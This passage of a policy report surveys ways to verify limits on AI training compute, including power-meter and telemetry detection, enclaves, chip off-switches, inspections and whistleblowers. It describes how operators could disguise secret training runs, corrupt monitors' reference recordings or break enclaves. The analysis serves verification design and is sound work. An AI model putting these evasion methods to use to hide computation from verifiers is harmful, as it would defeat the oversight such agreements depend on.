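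Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work an operator could fit within a plausible energy bill. On Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, one operation took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly depending on the number format. Even when the format was fixed at 16 bits, the cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. A cheat can run the declared job on cheap numbers and spend the energy it saves on a secret job:

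*hidden operations = (declared operations × range of energy per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation.*

In the worst case, the declared job uses 42% of the chip's capacity and each hidden operation uses 0.51 picojoules. The range of 1.09 picojoules then allows hidden work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or 90% of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about idle power adds another 26%, for a total of 116%. The total can exceed 100% because the hidden job can use an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast.

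This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, and that the hidden operations multiply zeros, which would not train anything. But in a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of a chip's capacity while using no more energy than a run with no hidden work.

Re-running the declared job to measure its real energy use would cut the worst case to 34% of the chip's peak capacity, but only if the verifier knew the chip's clock speed. No method of checking clock speed is ready for use, and without it the worst case stays at about 100%. If the verifier knew the clock speed and could also assume that the hidden work resembled real AI computing and that the chip was never cold and idle, the worst case would fall to 5.9%. At the 10,000-chip site, 5.9% of peak capacity would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days. This estimate is rough because the experiments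 measured individual chips.

### Telling training from ordinary use

If a rule allows a site to run finished models but not to train new ones, the verifier needs to recognise training. This worked well in several tests in 2026.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, to separate training from other work. The software was 98.2% accurate across nine chip models. Rahman and Tajdari then tried 20 kinds of disguise, each time testing the software on a kind it had not seen. It caught only 43% of the hardest cases, in which the evader had studied earlier versions of the detector. The method also requires readings that the operator can't alter, so it depends on secure hardware when used against a chip's owner.

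The false-alarm rate was about 3%, so most flags would be wrong if violations were rare. If 100 chips at the 10,000-chip site were secretly training, one round of checks would flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 others. Repeated checks would help only if the same harmless jobs did not keep causing false alarms.

An external probe does not rely on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200. From five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, they told training, ordinary AI use and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. The hardest disguise to detect trained a small add-on to a model in short bursts between ordinary requests. Detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but rose to at least 98% when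 they added a check for the brief dip in power that occurs when a model updates its weights. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Both methods learn from examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the declared work and treated anything different as suspicious. On one H200 running a small model, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training. It also caught all 188 secret training sessions mixed into ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

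The method has a serious weakness because the operator controls the chip while inspectors make their reference recordings. In one experiment, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level completely hid one kind of secret run. The monitor still detected openly run training and raised no unusual alarms, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and also test the monitor with disguised training.

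These sensors were on or beside the chip, whereas Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter for a whole site. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which produces a regular rhythm in the power supply. From five minutes of readings, the detector found this rhythm in at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise nearly doubled or more than tripled the computing needed for training.

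However, the main training run in the simulation accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. The simulated site also had four small training runs, each using about 1.25%, which the detector was supposed to ignore as background. A secret run using 1% of the site would have blended in with them. The result is good evidence that an operator would struggle to devote a whole site to training undetected, but it is little evidence about whether the detector would catch a run using 1%.

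In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected this kind of identification to be difficult against a state. The new tests gave more encouraging results, but none was run against a state's engineers. Recognising training is also not enough at a site that is allowed to train, because a secret run there could look just like a legal one.

### Why the tolerance shrinks

Baker and colleagues think outside monitoring probably suits the early years of an agreement best. It always misses some computing, and the same hidden share becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

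Suppose algorithms halve the computing needed for a given model every year, and the site's capacity doubles every year. After three years, 1% of the site could do what would take 64% of it today. Governments could compensate by lowering the legal limit, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. But if the limit falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, the verifier has to detect a hidden share one-tenth as large. The draft also bans some AI research, partly to slow the improvement in algorithms. Baker and colleagues add that outside monitoring could remain adequate for longer if societies became better at withstanding the harm a model could do.

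### Exact counts, but only on some chips

A tamper-resistant meter inside a chip could bring the error on that chip close to zero. But the total that a verifier misses also depends on how many chips the system covers:

*share missed = share of chips covered × error on those chips + share not covered.*

If outside monitors cover 98% of a country's chips and miss 6% of the work on them, they miss about 8% of all the work. Perfect enclaves on 60% of the chips miss up to 40%. If newer chips raised the enclaves' coverage to 98%, they would miss only 2%.

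One gap in the enclave approach is older chips such as the A100, which predates the generations for which Nvidia advertises trusted execution environments. At 40% of peak speed, about 250 A100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. Old chips gradually become too slow for the most advanced models, but they could still reach a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations.

Forbidden computing could also go undetected on unregistered chips. Smugglers may have brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, and one in a thousand of those could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 44 days. An H100 has a trusted execution environment, but a smuggler's customer has no reason to use it. A lock built into the chip could help, but only if the maker installed it before the chip went missing.

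Chips from makers outside the agreement would have neither the lock nor the meter. If a scheme perfectly monitored 99% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, 150,000 would remain unmonitored. Someone who gathered them all could perform 10²⁴ operations in under five hours.

Outside monitors work with chips of any age or make, but only at sites the verifier knows about. Both approaches need some other way to find hidden chips. Baker and colleagues point out that even compliance-locked chips provide assurance only after someone has found the chip factories and perhaps the older computing sites. They expect that work to rely on people and satellite images.

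### What people can report

A secret project needs people who know about it. Some of them may report it, and those trying to conceal it may contradict one another in interviews. Intelligence agencies can look for it without the host country's permission, although other countries may find their claims hard to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

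Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the verifier secures. All visits would last equally long, so that a long conversation would not expose a whistleblower. Staff could also compare their employer's declarations with what they knew of their own work. An engineer who had never heard of a secret run might still notice that the company had declared twice as many chips for a project as it used.

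These methods help with all four of the verifier's checks, and they also protect the equipment, because the people needed to defeat it could reveal what they did. A state might need specialists to find a flaw in an enclave or alter a chip's design. Defeating a power meter might require someone to install a hidden cable or corrupt the reference recordings.

Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, Meta credited 529 on Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95%. With 30 people, it would fall to 26%. The real chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff, watch them closely and tell each of them very little.

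AI is likely to reduce the number of people who witness a secret project. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies said AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. As AI takes over more research and engineering, a secret project will need fewer people. Developers could train AI systems to refuse such work and report it. The people running the project could remove that training, but doing so would add a few human witnesses.

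Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved even if AI does all the engineering, including senior managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. Builders would be useful witnesses to a hidden site, but they would be far less likely to notice a secret job on 1% of the chips in an existing data centre.

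## What each approach costs in money, time and exposure to abuse

Published cost figures for these controls are incomplete. Ansari's April 2026 study rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms but leaves out their economic costs, and many figures in other work are goals or illustrations rather than estimates. The available figures still give a rough idea of where the money would go. Most spending on inspectable controls would be on people and large numbers of fairly simple devices, while most spending on secure enclaves would be on development and, if a serious flaw were found, on replacing chips.

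### Setting up, running and replacing

The largest figure, $120 billion, illustrates the cost of replacing 4 million chips with an unfixable flaw at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues chose 4 million because one study estimated that Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre GPUs in 2023. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would cost more than $450 billion to replace at the same price.

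The real loss would probably be smaller, because owners replace these chips every few years anyway. An owner who has to scrap a chip halfway through its useful life loses roughly half its value. But if a flaw were found just after a big purchase, the owner would lose nearly the full price. Replacements would also take time to make. Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 4 million would have taken at least two years at that rate.

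A flaw in a network tap or power meter is cheaper to fix, because the owner can replace the sensor and keep the chip. But Baker and colleagues think that close monitoring might need a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. If the world's AI chips were all H100s, they would need 15 million sensors at one per chip, about 1.9 million at one per eight-chip server, or about 208,000 at one per 72-chip rack. Using fewer sensors would make it easier to hide work.

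Cankaya's figure of under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1%, is a goal rather than an estimate. For a $30,000 chip, 1% would leave $300 for that chip's share of all the equipment and installation. The estimates for individual parts are encouraging. Taps at a data centre's edge would cost an estimated less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, and storing the traffic less than 1%. Shielding, guards and the isolated computers would add to this.

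FlexHEG, the proposal to seal each AI chip in a case with a simpler processor that checks its work, has a similar goal. Petrie and Aarne say the added hardware should not significantly raise the cost of a data centre. They roughly guess that a significant increase would be 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if owners need the hardware to satisfy regulations, and 20% if leaders strongly support it. These percentages describe how much owners might tolerate, not how much the hardware would cost.

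They do estimate the cost of developing it. A major outside programme would take $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for the separate tasks add up to about 50 to 90 person-years:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing tamper-evident cases to AI servers | 2–10 |
| Study existing network cards, then design an open processor | 12–44 |
| Build a reliable record of what the chips computed | About 24 |
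| Write software that checks the record against the rules | 14 or more |

The total excludes the cost of combining and installing the parts. Even so, development would cost little compared with the chips it was meant to protect, since $100 million is about a thirtieth of the price of 100,000 H100s. The philanthropic money described earlier would cover only the low end of the range.

Controls built into a chip might add very little to its cost. Ansari describes Petrie's design for off-switches, which would put 10,000 small locks on a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together the locks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari considers this allowance tight, because smartcards and payment terminals have needed considerable extra circuitry to resist attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

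Running costs depend mainly on staff. Cankaya's design needs continuous monitoring of the outside perimeter, the monitoring equipment's cabling and everyone who enters the data centre. One guard post staffed around the clock takes at least four full-time people. If a site had ten posts and each guard cost $100,000 a year, guarding it would cost a little over $4 million a year, or about 0.14% of the price of 100,000 H100s.

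For now, enclaves could save much of this money mainly where the opponent is weak or the stakes are low. In principle, enclaves could provide proof of what a chip did even in an unguarded building, so inspectors would need to make few visits. But attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop required only brief access to the server and cheap parts, so a verifier facing a capable opponent would still need guards and seals.

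### What could work now, and what has to wait

| What the control needs | Examples | When it could work |
|---|---|---|
| People and records that already exist | Site visits, interviews, cloud companies' billing records, readings from a site's power meter | Now |
| Software or devices added to existing chips | Timed location checks, network taps, tamper-evident cases | From months to a few years |
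| New chips | Dedicated security modules, tamper-resistant meters, built-in off-switches | About 4 to 8 years until older chips no longer matter for the most advanced work |

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new equipment, and Baker and colleagues think states could set them up on short notice. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. These records don't cover chips that a company owns and runs itself.

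Cankaya's figure of weeks or months for installation with chips already in use is also a goal. Nearly all the parts are on sale, but the small trusted checkers in the isolated computers may need custom designs. Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They think data-centre verification could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. That would include building their neutral data centre.

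Trusted execution environments are available today, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers them usable at a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive. For extremely sensitive work, it expects verification to require serious investment in data-centre security.

FlexHEG falls into both of the later groups. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a "best-effort" tamper-evident case that fits existing data centres would take one to three years. They give tamper resistance lower priority, partly because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their models from theft.

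The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for new chips is less certain than its decimal places suggest, because the time allowed for the redesign is a rough guess. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but Petrie and Aarne mention sources who say a major change takes three years, which would narrow the total to 5.7 to 6.9 years. If growth in computing power slowed, older chips would stay useful for longer, which would lengthen the wait.

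In their overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, but they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated their rules can be. The first flexHEGs would therefore probably suit a cooperative company better than a hostile state.

### The argument that time is running out

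Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms into those that are usable now, those that need only engineering, those that need research because no working prototype exists, and those that are speculative. The study then asks which ones different kinds of agreement would need. A domestic regulator can do a lot with what exists, such as cloud records and the power to cut off a customer. A treaty among many countries would depend mainly on six mechanisms:

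- meters inside chips that count operations
- proofs of how a developer trained a model
- flexHEG
- off-switches inside chips
- physical inspections
- controls on chip factories and their equipment

The first four on this list need research. Ansari calls this a mismatch between what governments need and what engineers can deliver, and argues that it is urgent because the conditions that make hardware controls possible may not last. A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, so a handful of governments could require a new feature in almost every chip, but China is investing heavily in its own chipmaking. Developers are also learning to train models with less computing power and to spread training across distant sites. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

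Ansari uses the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development and adds four years for the chips to become widespread. Work that started when the study appeared would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari expects the leverage from concentrated manufacturing to fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Only the fastest schedule would finish before the pessimistic date, while the slowest would finish less than two years before the optimistic one.

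The case for starting research soon is strong, but the closing dates are scenarios. Concentrated manufacturing matters most when one group of countries wants to impose a feature on everyone else. A treaty that included China could require Chinese factories to build in the same feature, although inspectors would then have more factories to watch. Taps and meters work with chips from any maker, so they would be less affected if manufacturing spread. Training across many small sites would also make inspection harder.

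Some of the study's ratings are also out of date. It treats the lack of protection across many linked GPUs as a central limit of trusted execution environments, but Nvidia's Blackwell generation offers that protection. It found no published error rates for detecting training from power readings, but researchers have since measured some. However, DDRop showed in September that attestation is less mature as a defense against a server's owner than it had seemed.

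Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that assume unfinished mechanisms already work, because such laws would be unenforceable and damage regulators' credibility. Ansari instead recommends funding the research and, in the meantime, agreeing on chip registers, identity checks for cloud customers and security standards. Those steps are useful whichever approach prevails.

### Shut-off powers and the dispute over Nvidia's chips

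An off-switch built to disable smuggled chips can also disable chips in legitimate use, such as a hospital's. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's objections in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argues that a built-in off-switch creates a single point of failure that hackers or hostile states could exploit, and compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

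Reber and CNAS both use the Clipper chip as their historical example. Researchers found basic flaws in it after it was introduced in 1993. Reber accepts software that locates or monitors chips if customers choose to use it and control it themselves.

The post followed a dispute with China. After the United States lifted restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chips had hidden access points, according to *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (Kicevski, 2025). Nvidia's denial was also aimed at Washington, where it urged policymakers to reject proposals for such features, according to *Nvidia warns of "disaster" if it has to put kill switch* (Brodkin, 2025).

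Nvidia's denial may well be true, but China has no easy way to check the circuits and confirm it. American discussion of location checks and shut-off powers gives foreign buyers reason to worry even about chips that have neither. A published design that buyers could compare with a sample of finished chips would address China's concern better than a denial.

The objections are strongest against a secret switch, but the proposals mostly involve public rules and data-centre chips, not the game consoles and scanners that Reber also mentions. Some proposals stop short of a complete shutdown. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. That would still be a shutdown for most practical purposes, and the warning about a single point of failure applies equally to public and hidden locks.

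Reber's alternative has the opposite weakness. Software that the customer controls helps an honest customer, but a smuggler can leave it off. Nvidia has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed its Fleet Intelligence software to help detect and prevent smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

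### What several signatures protect against

As a safeguard, supporters of built-in controls propose separating checking from enforcement. In the flexHEG design, enforcement is optional, so a chip's owner could use the extra processor only to prove what the chip had done. A violation would then lead to a fine or a diplomatic response instead of a disabled chip. If enforcement is used, anyone from the owner to a group of states could set the rules. The circuit that destroys a chip when someone opens its case would be separate from the processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

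The separation between checking and enforcement depends on the update process. If the hardware can block a chip, a later update could turn blocking on. Petrie and Aarne write that a device used only for checking can leave updates to its owner, because its reports would show which rules it was running. Enforcement needs compulsory updates, usually through a licence that expires. Refusing to renew that licence would stop the chip as surely as a remote command.

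The other safeguard is to require several parties to approve any change. Suppose a single key controls the chips and has a 5% chance of being stolen. If five of seven keys must sign instead, and each has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of a thief getting enough of them is about 6 in a million.

But if a chip needs five signatures to keep running, three key holders can shut it down by refusing to sign. If shutting it down takes five signatures, the same refusal keeps it running. If each holder has a 5% chance of refusing or being unable to sign, the chance that at least three don't sign is about 0.4%, more than 600 times the chance of the theft. Allies may also vote together, which would make either outcome more likely. A state that worries mainly about being cut off should therefore ask for rules that keep its chips running unless enough key holders sign to shut them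 down.

The parties could also use an update to change the voting rules. Petrie and Aarne point out that a firm promise never to make certain changes would require a part of the system that no update can alter. Nobody could then repair a flaw in that part without the owners' cooperation. No system can guarantee both that the key holders can fix anything and that they can never add a new restriction.

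Cankaya's design mostly avoids shut-off powers because its splitters only copy light. But the active wardens sit in the path of the traffic, where they rewrite free fields, so a faulty or sabotaged one could cut a site's connection. The prover could at least see which device had failed and replace it, which is impossible with a lock inside a chip.

### Spying on companies and on their users

An inspector who can walk through a data centre can also learn trade secrets, and a monitoring device might have hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. In nuclear inspections, the host's representatives stay with the inspectors at all times. For devices, Baker and colleagues suggest that all sides use the same simple, open design and that provers scan each device and take apart a random sample. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it harder to leak data and would stop a hostile verifier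 from signalling many devices at once.

Cankaya considers how a verifier might bribe or plant people, and suggests that a prover could insist on inspection teams from varied backgrounds whose members watch one another. More subtly, a verifier could rig its machine in the isolated system to give a wrong verdict. The mismatch would block the report, and whether a report appears reveals one bit of information. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

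For ordinary users, the stored records are the greater risk. Because Cankaya's design requires the prover to keep the monitored traffic or be able to reproduce it, a chatbot company might need to archive conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The verifier never receives this archive, but the company's own government or a court could demand it. Rechecking old records with new software helps catch cheats, but it would also let governments judge old conversations by rules that did not exist at the time.

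A well-designed enclave could protect users' privacy better, because it can check a conversation as it happens, release only a verdict and keep nothing. Power meters are even more private, since their readings reveal little about what anyone wrote. Identity checks and cloud records fall in between. Ansari notes that they expose what customers do with their computing, and that sharing such data between Europe and the United States raises legal problems.

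Limiting the rules to very large users would protect most people from being monitored directly. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to thousands of chips running for months. But traffic from the customers of a large cloud company or chatbot would still pass through a monitored site, so their protection would have to come from limits on what the verifier can ask and how long the prover keeps the data.

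### Who can check for themselves

A small country could run site visits, seals and interviews with a modest staff if other countries let its inspectors in. It could also set up a few servers for timed location checks, or repeat someone else's measurements. A company needs only ordinary software to check the signature on an attestation report. In each case, though, doing the inexpensive part may not remove the need for trust. A company that checks a signed report, for example, still has to trust the chipmaker's keys.

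Cankaya's way of avoiding shared chips is harder for small states than for the United States and China, which can at least try to make all the processors they rely on. Most countries have no advanced chip industry, so they would have to borrow an ally's equipment or rely on a machine made by a third party. They could still examine the splitters and cables themselves.

Anyone can download the plans for an open enclave design, but comparing them with a finished chip takes a specialised laboratory. Several small countries could share a laboratory and choose their own random samples of chips, for far less than it would cost to build a chip industry.

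Intelligence gathering is even more unequal. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each has a strong interest in exposing the other's violations. This works only for violations that one of the two would want to expose, so it would not help if both quietly decided to ignore a rule that mainly protected other countries.

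Fixed costs also favour large companies. If Cankaya's three racks of isolated computers each held 72 AI chips, they would add 216 chips, which is 0.2% of a site with 100,000 chips but nearly 11% of a site with 2,000, already above the 10% target. The ten guard posts would cost the smaller site about 7% of the price of its chips every year. Small operators could share an isolated system or rent space in a monitored building, but renting would make them dependent on cloud companies that some of them compete with.

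Buyers of American chips already depend on the US government and on chipmakers, even without a lock in the hardware. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the United States began requiring an export licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Earlier that month, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

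Those measures mainly affect future purchases, but a remote lock would extend the same power to chips a country had already bought and built services around. Ansari expects many chip-importing states to reject it for that reason, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot switch off a member's reactors. The study also cites a warning that countries with little computing power have little chance of influencing AI through chip controls.

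Enclaves could nevertheless give weaker states secure access to a leading model, which inspection can't. Petrie and colleagues describe a leading developer placing its model on sealed chips in another country. That country could use the model privately but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer couldn't take it back. For a state that will never train a leading model, such access might be worth more than the right to inspect someone else's data centre. The state would have to insist that the chips could run the model permanently without a new licence, and accept that some security flaws might then go unrepaired.

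## When replacing one approach with the other weakens control

A government on a tight budget may want to pay for secure hardware by cutting inspections, or to drop secure hardware because it trusts inspectors more. Adding a new control is safer than replacing the old one, because the old one keeps working if the new one fails.

A replacement also has to do the same job. Suppose inspectors find 60% of hidden sites, while attestation reports expose 95% of false declarations about known sites. If a government replaces the inspectors with more attestation, its chance of finding a hidden site falls from 60% to zero, because attestation covers only known sites. Anyone who wants to cheat will then build a hidden site.

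### Controls that depend on each other

A timed location check still depends on secure hardware, because it works only if the chip protects its key. The verifier also has to know which chips should respond, which is why IAPS suggested combining timing with a central chip register. When a chip doesn't respond, someone has to go and look for it.

Secure hardware in turn depends on inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that if secure boot is tamper-evident but not tamper-proof, the verifier needs random inspections to check for signs of tampering. Without them, a prover could tamper with the hardware unnoticed. Even CNAS, which favours controls built into chips, says such controls would need a way to track who owns each chip and, where required, inspections for tampering.

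Harack and colleagues use the term "compound verification" for combining controls so that one covers another's weakness. In their example, a prover might defeat a TEE by attacking the chip, but has fewer chances to attack it if the verifier monitors chips from the factory through to their use.

Designs that avoid shared chips also have gaps. A reader commenting on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's working paper, objected that rivals would at least need chip tracking that both trusted. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but left it out of the design because the solutions seemed more political than technical.

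### A model of replacement

The following model uses invented numbers, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose inspectors have a 60% chance of catching any one violation. A sound enclave has a 95% chance, but there is a 50% chance that the prover has secretly broken it, in which case it catches nothing. The enclave's overall chance of catching one violation is

*0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.*

Replacing the inspectors with the enclave would therefore lower the chance from 60% to 47.5%, even though a sound enclave is much better than an inspector.

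If the verifier uses both inspection and the enclave, a violation goes undetected only if both miss it. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%, with a sound enclave and 40% with a broken one. The average is 21%, so using both catches 79% of single violations.

The gap widens if the prover breaks the rule three times and one detection is enough to expose it. Inspectors get three separate chances and miss all three violations only 6.4% of the time. The enclave's chance of catching a violation hardly improves, because the flaw that hid one violation hides the others too.

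| Control | Chance of catching one violation | Chance of catching at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection alone | 60% | 94% |
| Enclave alone | 47.5% | 50% |
| Both | 79% | 97% |

For a single violation, the enclave is the better choice if

*0.95 × (1 − chance it is broken) > 0.6,*

which means that the chance of a break must be below about 37%. For three violations, it must be below about 6%. For ten, it must be about one in 10,000. A verifier who worries about cheating that goes on for years therefore needs far more confidence in an enclave before sending the inspectors home.

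These averages describe what the verifier knows, but the prover usually knows whether it has broken the enclave, which matters a great deal for deterrence. Suppose the penalty is twice the gain from cheating, so that any detection rate above 50% deters. A prover that has broken the enclave can cheat freely if the enclave is the only check, but if inspectors are still working, it has a 60% chance of being caught, which is enough to deter it.

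The chance that someone will break the enclave also depends on whether inspectors visit. Suppose regular visits keep that chance at 20%. The enclave alone would then catch 76% of single violations, compared with the inspectors' 60%, so a finance ministry might cancel the visits. But if the chance of a break then rises to 50%, the enclave would catch only 47.5%. The comparison therefore has to use the chance of a break after the visits stop, which is harder to estimate.

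### How shared weaknesses change the result

The model overstates inspectors' chance of catching at least one of several violations because it treats each detection as independent. If the prover has bribed the inspectors or perfected a trick, they may miss every violation. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, and that inspectors otherwise catch 75% of violations. They would still catch a single violation 60% of the time, but their chance of catching at least one of three would drop from 94% to 79%. For three violations, the enclave would then be the better choice if its chance of being broken were below about 21%, instead of 6%.

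The model may also underestimate enclaves because it assumes that one break defeats every check. That is true of a design flaw or a stolen master key. But if each chip has its own key and the prover must extract the keys one at a time, the breaks are closer to independent. With the same 50% chance of a break for each chip, a verifier would have about an 86% chance of catching at least one of three violations on different chips.

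*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* applies similar reasoning inside a chip, proposing thousands of locks that each check for permission separately. The same researchers had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, but a skilled physical attacker might need to defeat only one part of it. Using many locks should help against someone who attacks them one by one, but identical locks could share a design flaw, and a forged permission that opened one would probably open the rest.

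When the verifier uses both controls, they can fail together. Suppose the enclave is equally likely to be sound or broken. Inspectors catch 80% of violations when it is sound but only 40% when it is broken, because the insider who broke it also warns the prover about visits. The inspectors still catch 60% on average, but the two controls together catch about 70% of single violations, compared with 79% if they failed independently.

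### When inspectable controls are a poor substitute for enclaves

Replacing an enclave with open inspection weakens control most when a rule concerns what the chips computed. Cankaya's examples include using only approved models, not helping people commit fraud, and keeping an AI system's reasoning readable to humans. Cankaya expects totals, such as the number of operations or the split between training and ordinary use, to reveal too little about secret violations of such rules. If site visits had only a 5% chance of catching a violation, an enclave would do better in the model comparing the two approaches unless its chance of being broken exceeded about 95%.

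Network taps can provide evidence about content, but Cankaya's design still needs a small enclave to judge that evidence. For rules about content, a verifier can replace the enclave in every chip with one enclave in a guarded room, but it can't easily do without enclaves.

Outside controls can also miss small amounts of hidden computing. The power-meter experiments showed that a meter can miss 6% of a chip's capacity even under favourable assumptions. Harack and colleagues note that fairly little use of a model might be enough to help someone make a biological or cyber weapon, so a verifier might have to examine a large share of what the model does. Software in an enclave could screen every request, while a random sample would probably miss a single dangerous one.

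This disadvantage is smaller if the verifier can limit what leaves the site, as in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, though a short answer might still escape.

Inspectors also need access, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that countries may find on-site inspections intrusive and worry about privacy and sovereignty. If a treaty allows 18 visits a year, as New START did, and a country has 500 data centres, inspectors have a 3.6% chance of visiting any particular one that year. Even if they caught every violation at the sites they visited, an enclave would be more likely to catch a violation at a single data centre unless its chance of being broken were above 96%.

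But rare visits also give the prover more time to attack the enclave, and fewer people will look for marks of tampering. An enclave can replace inspectors at such sites only if it is close to tamper-proof. Governments could reduce the problem by making access easier. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment, since inspectors learn little that is sensitive from walking past the AI servers themselves.

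Some violations also need to be stopped immediately. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. If inspectors came every three months, they would find the evidence about six weeks later on average, and by then the prover could have copied the model elsewhere. Similarly, a check on the machine running a chatbot can block an answer before the user sees it, but Harack and colleagues warn that a separate checking site might not notice a violation for some time.

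Giving up automatic enforcement is a loss only if the enforcement would have worked. It might work against a company or a small smuggler, but nobody has yet built a version that would reliably stop a determined state.

### When enclaves are a poor substitute for inspectors

Harack and colleagues write that a great power's unrestricted physical access to hardware undermines every control that depends on that hardware. They recommend assuming that a system has security flaws unless experts have examined it intensively for years or decades. A verifier who followed this advice would put the chance of a break in an unguarded enclave close to 100% and expect the enclave to provide almost no control.

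The two sides may also disagree about the chance that someone has compromised the enclave. Suppose American officials put it at 10% for an Nvidia enclave and Chinese officials put it at 70%. By the American estimate, the enclave would catch about 86% of single violations, so replacing inspectors with it would be an improvement. By the Chinese estimate, it would catch under 29%, less than half of what inspectors would catch. Both sides could be reasoning correctly from what they know, but an agreement needs both to accept the replacement.

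The average detection rate for enclaves is misleading when older chips lack them, because a cheat will use those chips. If sound enclaves cover 60% of a country's chips and catch 95% of violations there, they would catch 57% of violations spread evenly across all chips, which is nearly as good as inspection. But they would catch none if the cheat used only the 40% of chips without enclaves.

New features inside chips would take years to spread, so a government that cut inspections in expectation of them would have neither form of control in the meantime.

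Governments might also cut inspections because they assume the enclave works. A broken enclave can keep reporting that everything is in order, and even years of these reports can look the same as reports of honest behaviour. In the model, officials who assumed the enclave was sound would think they caught 95% of single violations when the true figure was zero. Ansari warns that policies which ignore how people might defeat a control could create "a false sense of security" and delay better ones.

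### Three cases

The table applies these conditions to export enforcement, a national rule and an agreement between rivals.

| Condition | Smugglers and export rules | Companies under a national rule | Rival powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harder to replace enclaves if:** | | | |
| The rule concerns what was computed | Mostly no, it concerns where chips are | Often | Often |
| Small hidden amounts matter | A few lost chips matter little | Depends on the rule | Yes, and more each year |
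| Access is rare | Yes | No, the law can require it | Depends on the treaty, and can end |
| Violations must be stopped at once | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, if one run could give a lasting advantage |
| **Harder to replace inspectors if:** | | | |
| The opponent is a state | Sometimes, behind the buyer | No | Yes |
| The verifier distrusts the maker | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes, on at least one side |
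| Many older chips exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action is needed soon | Yes, smuggling is under way | Depends on the rule | Likely, especially after a crisis |
| Officials may cut inspections | Yes, they are already scarce | Yes | Less likely if the treaty fixes their number |

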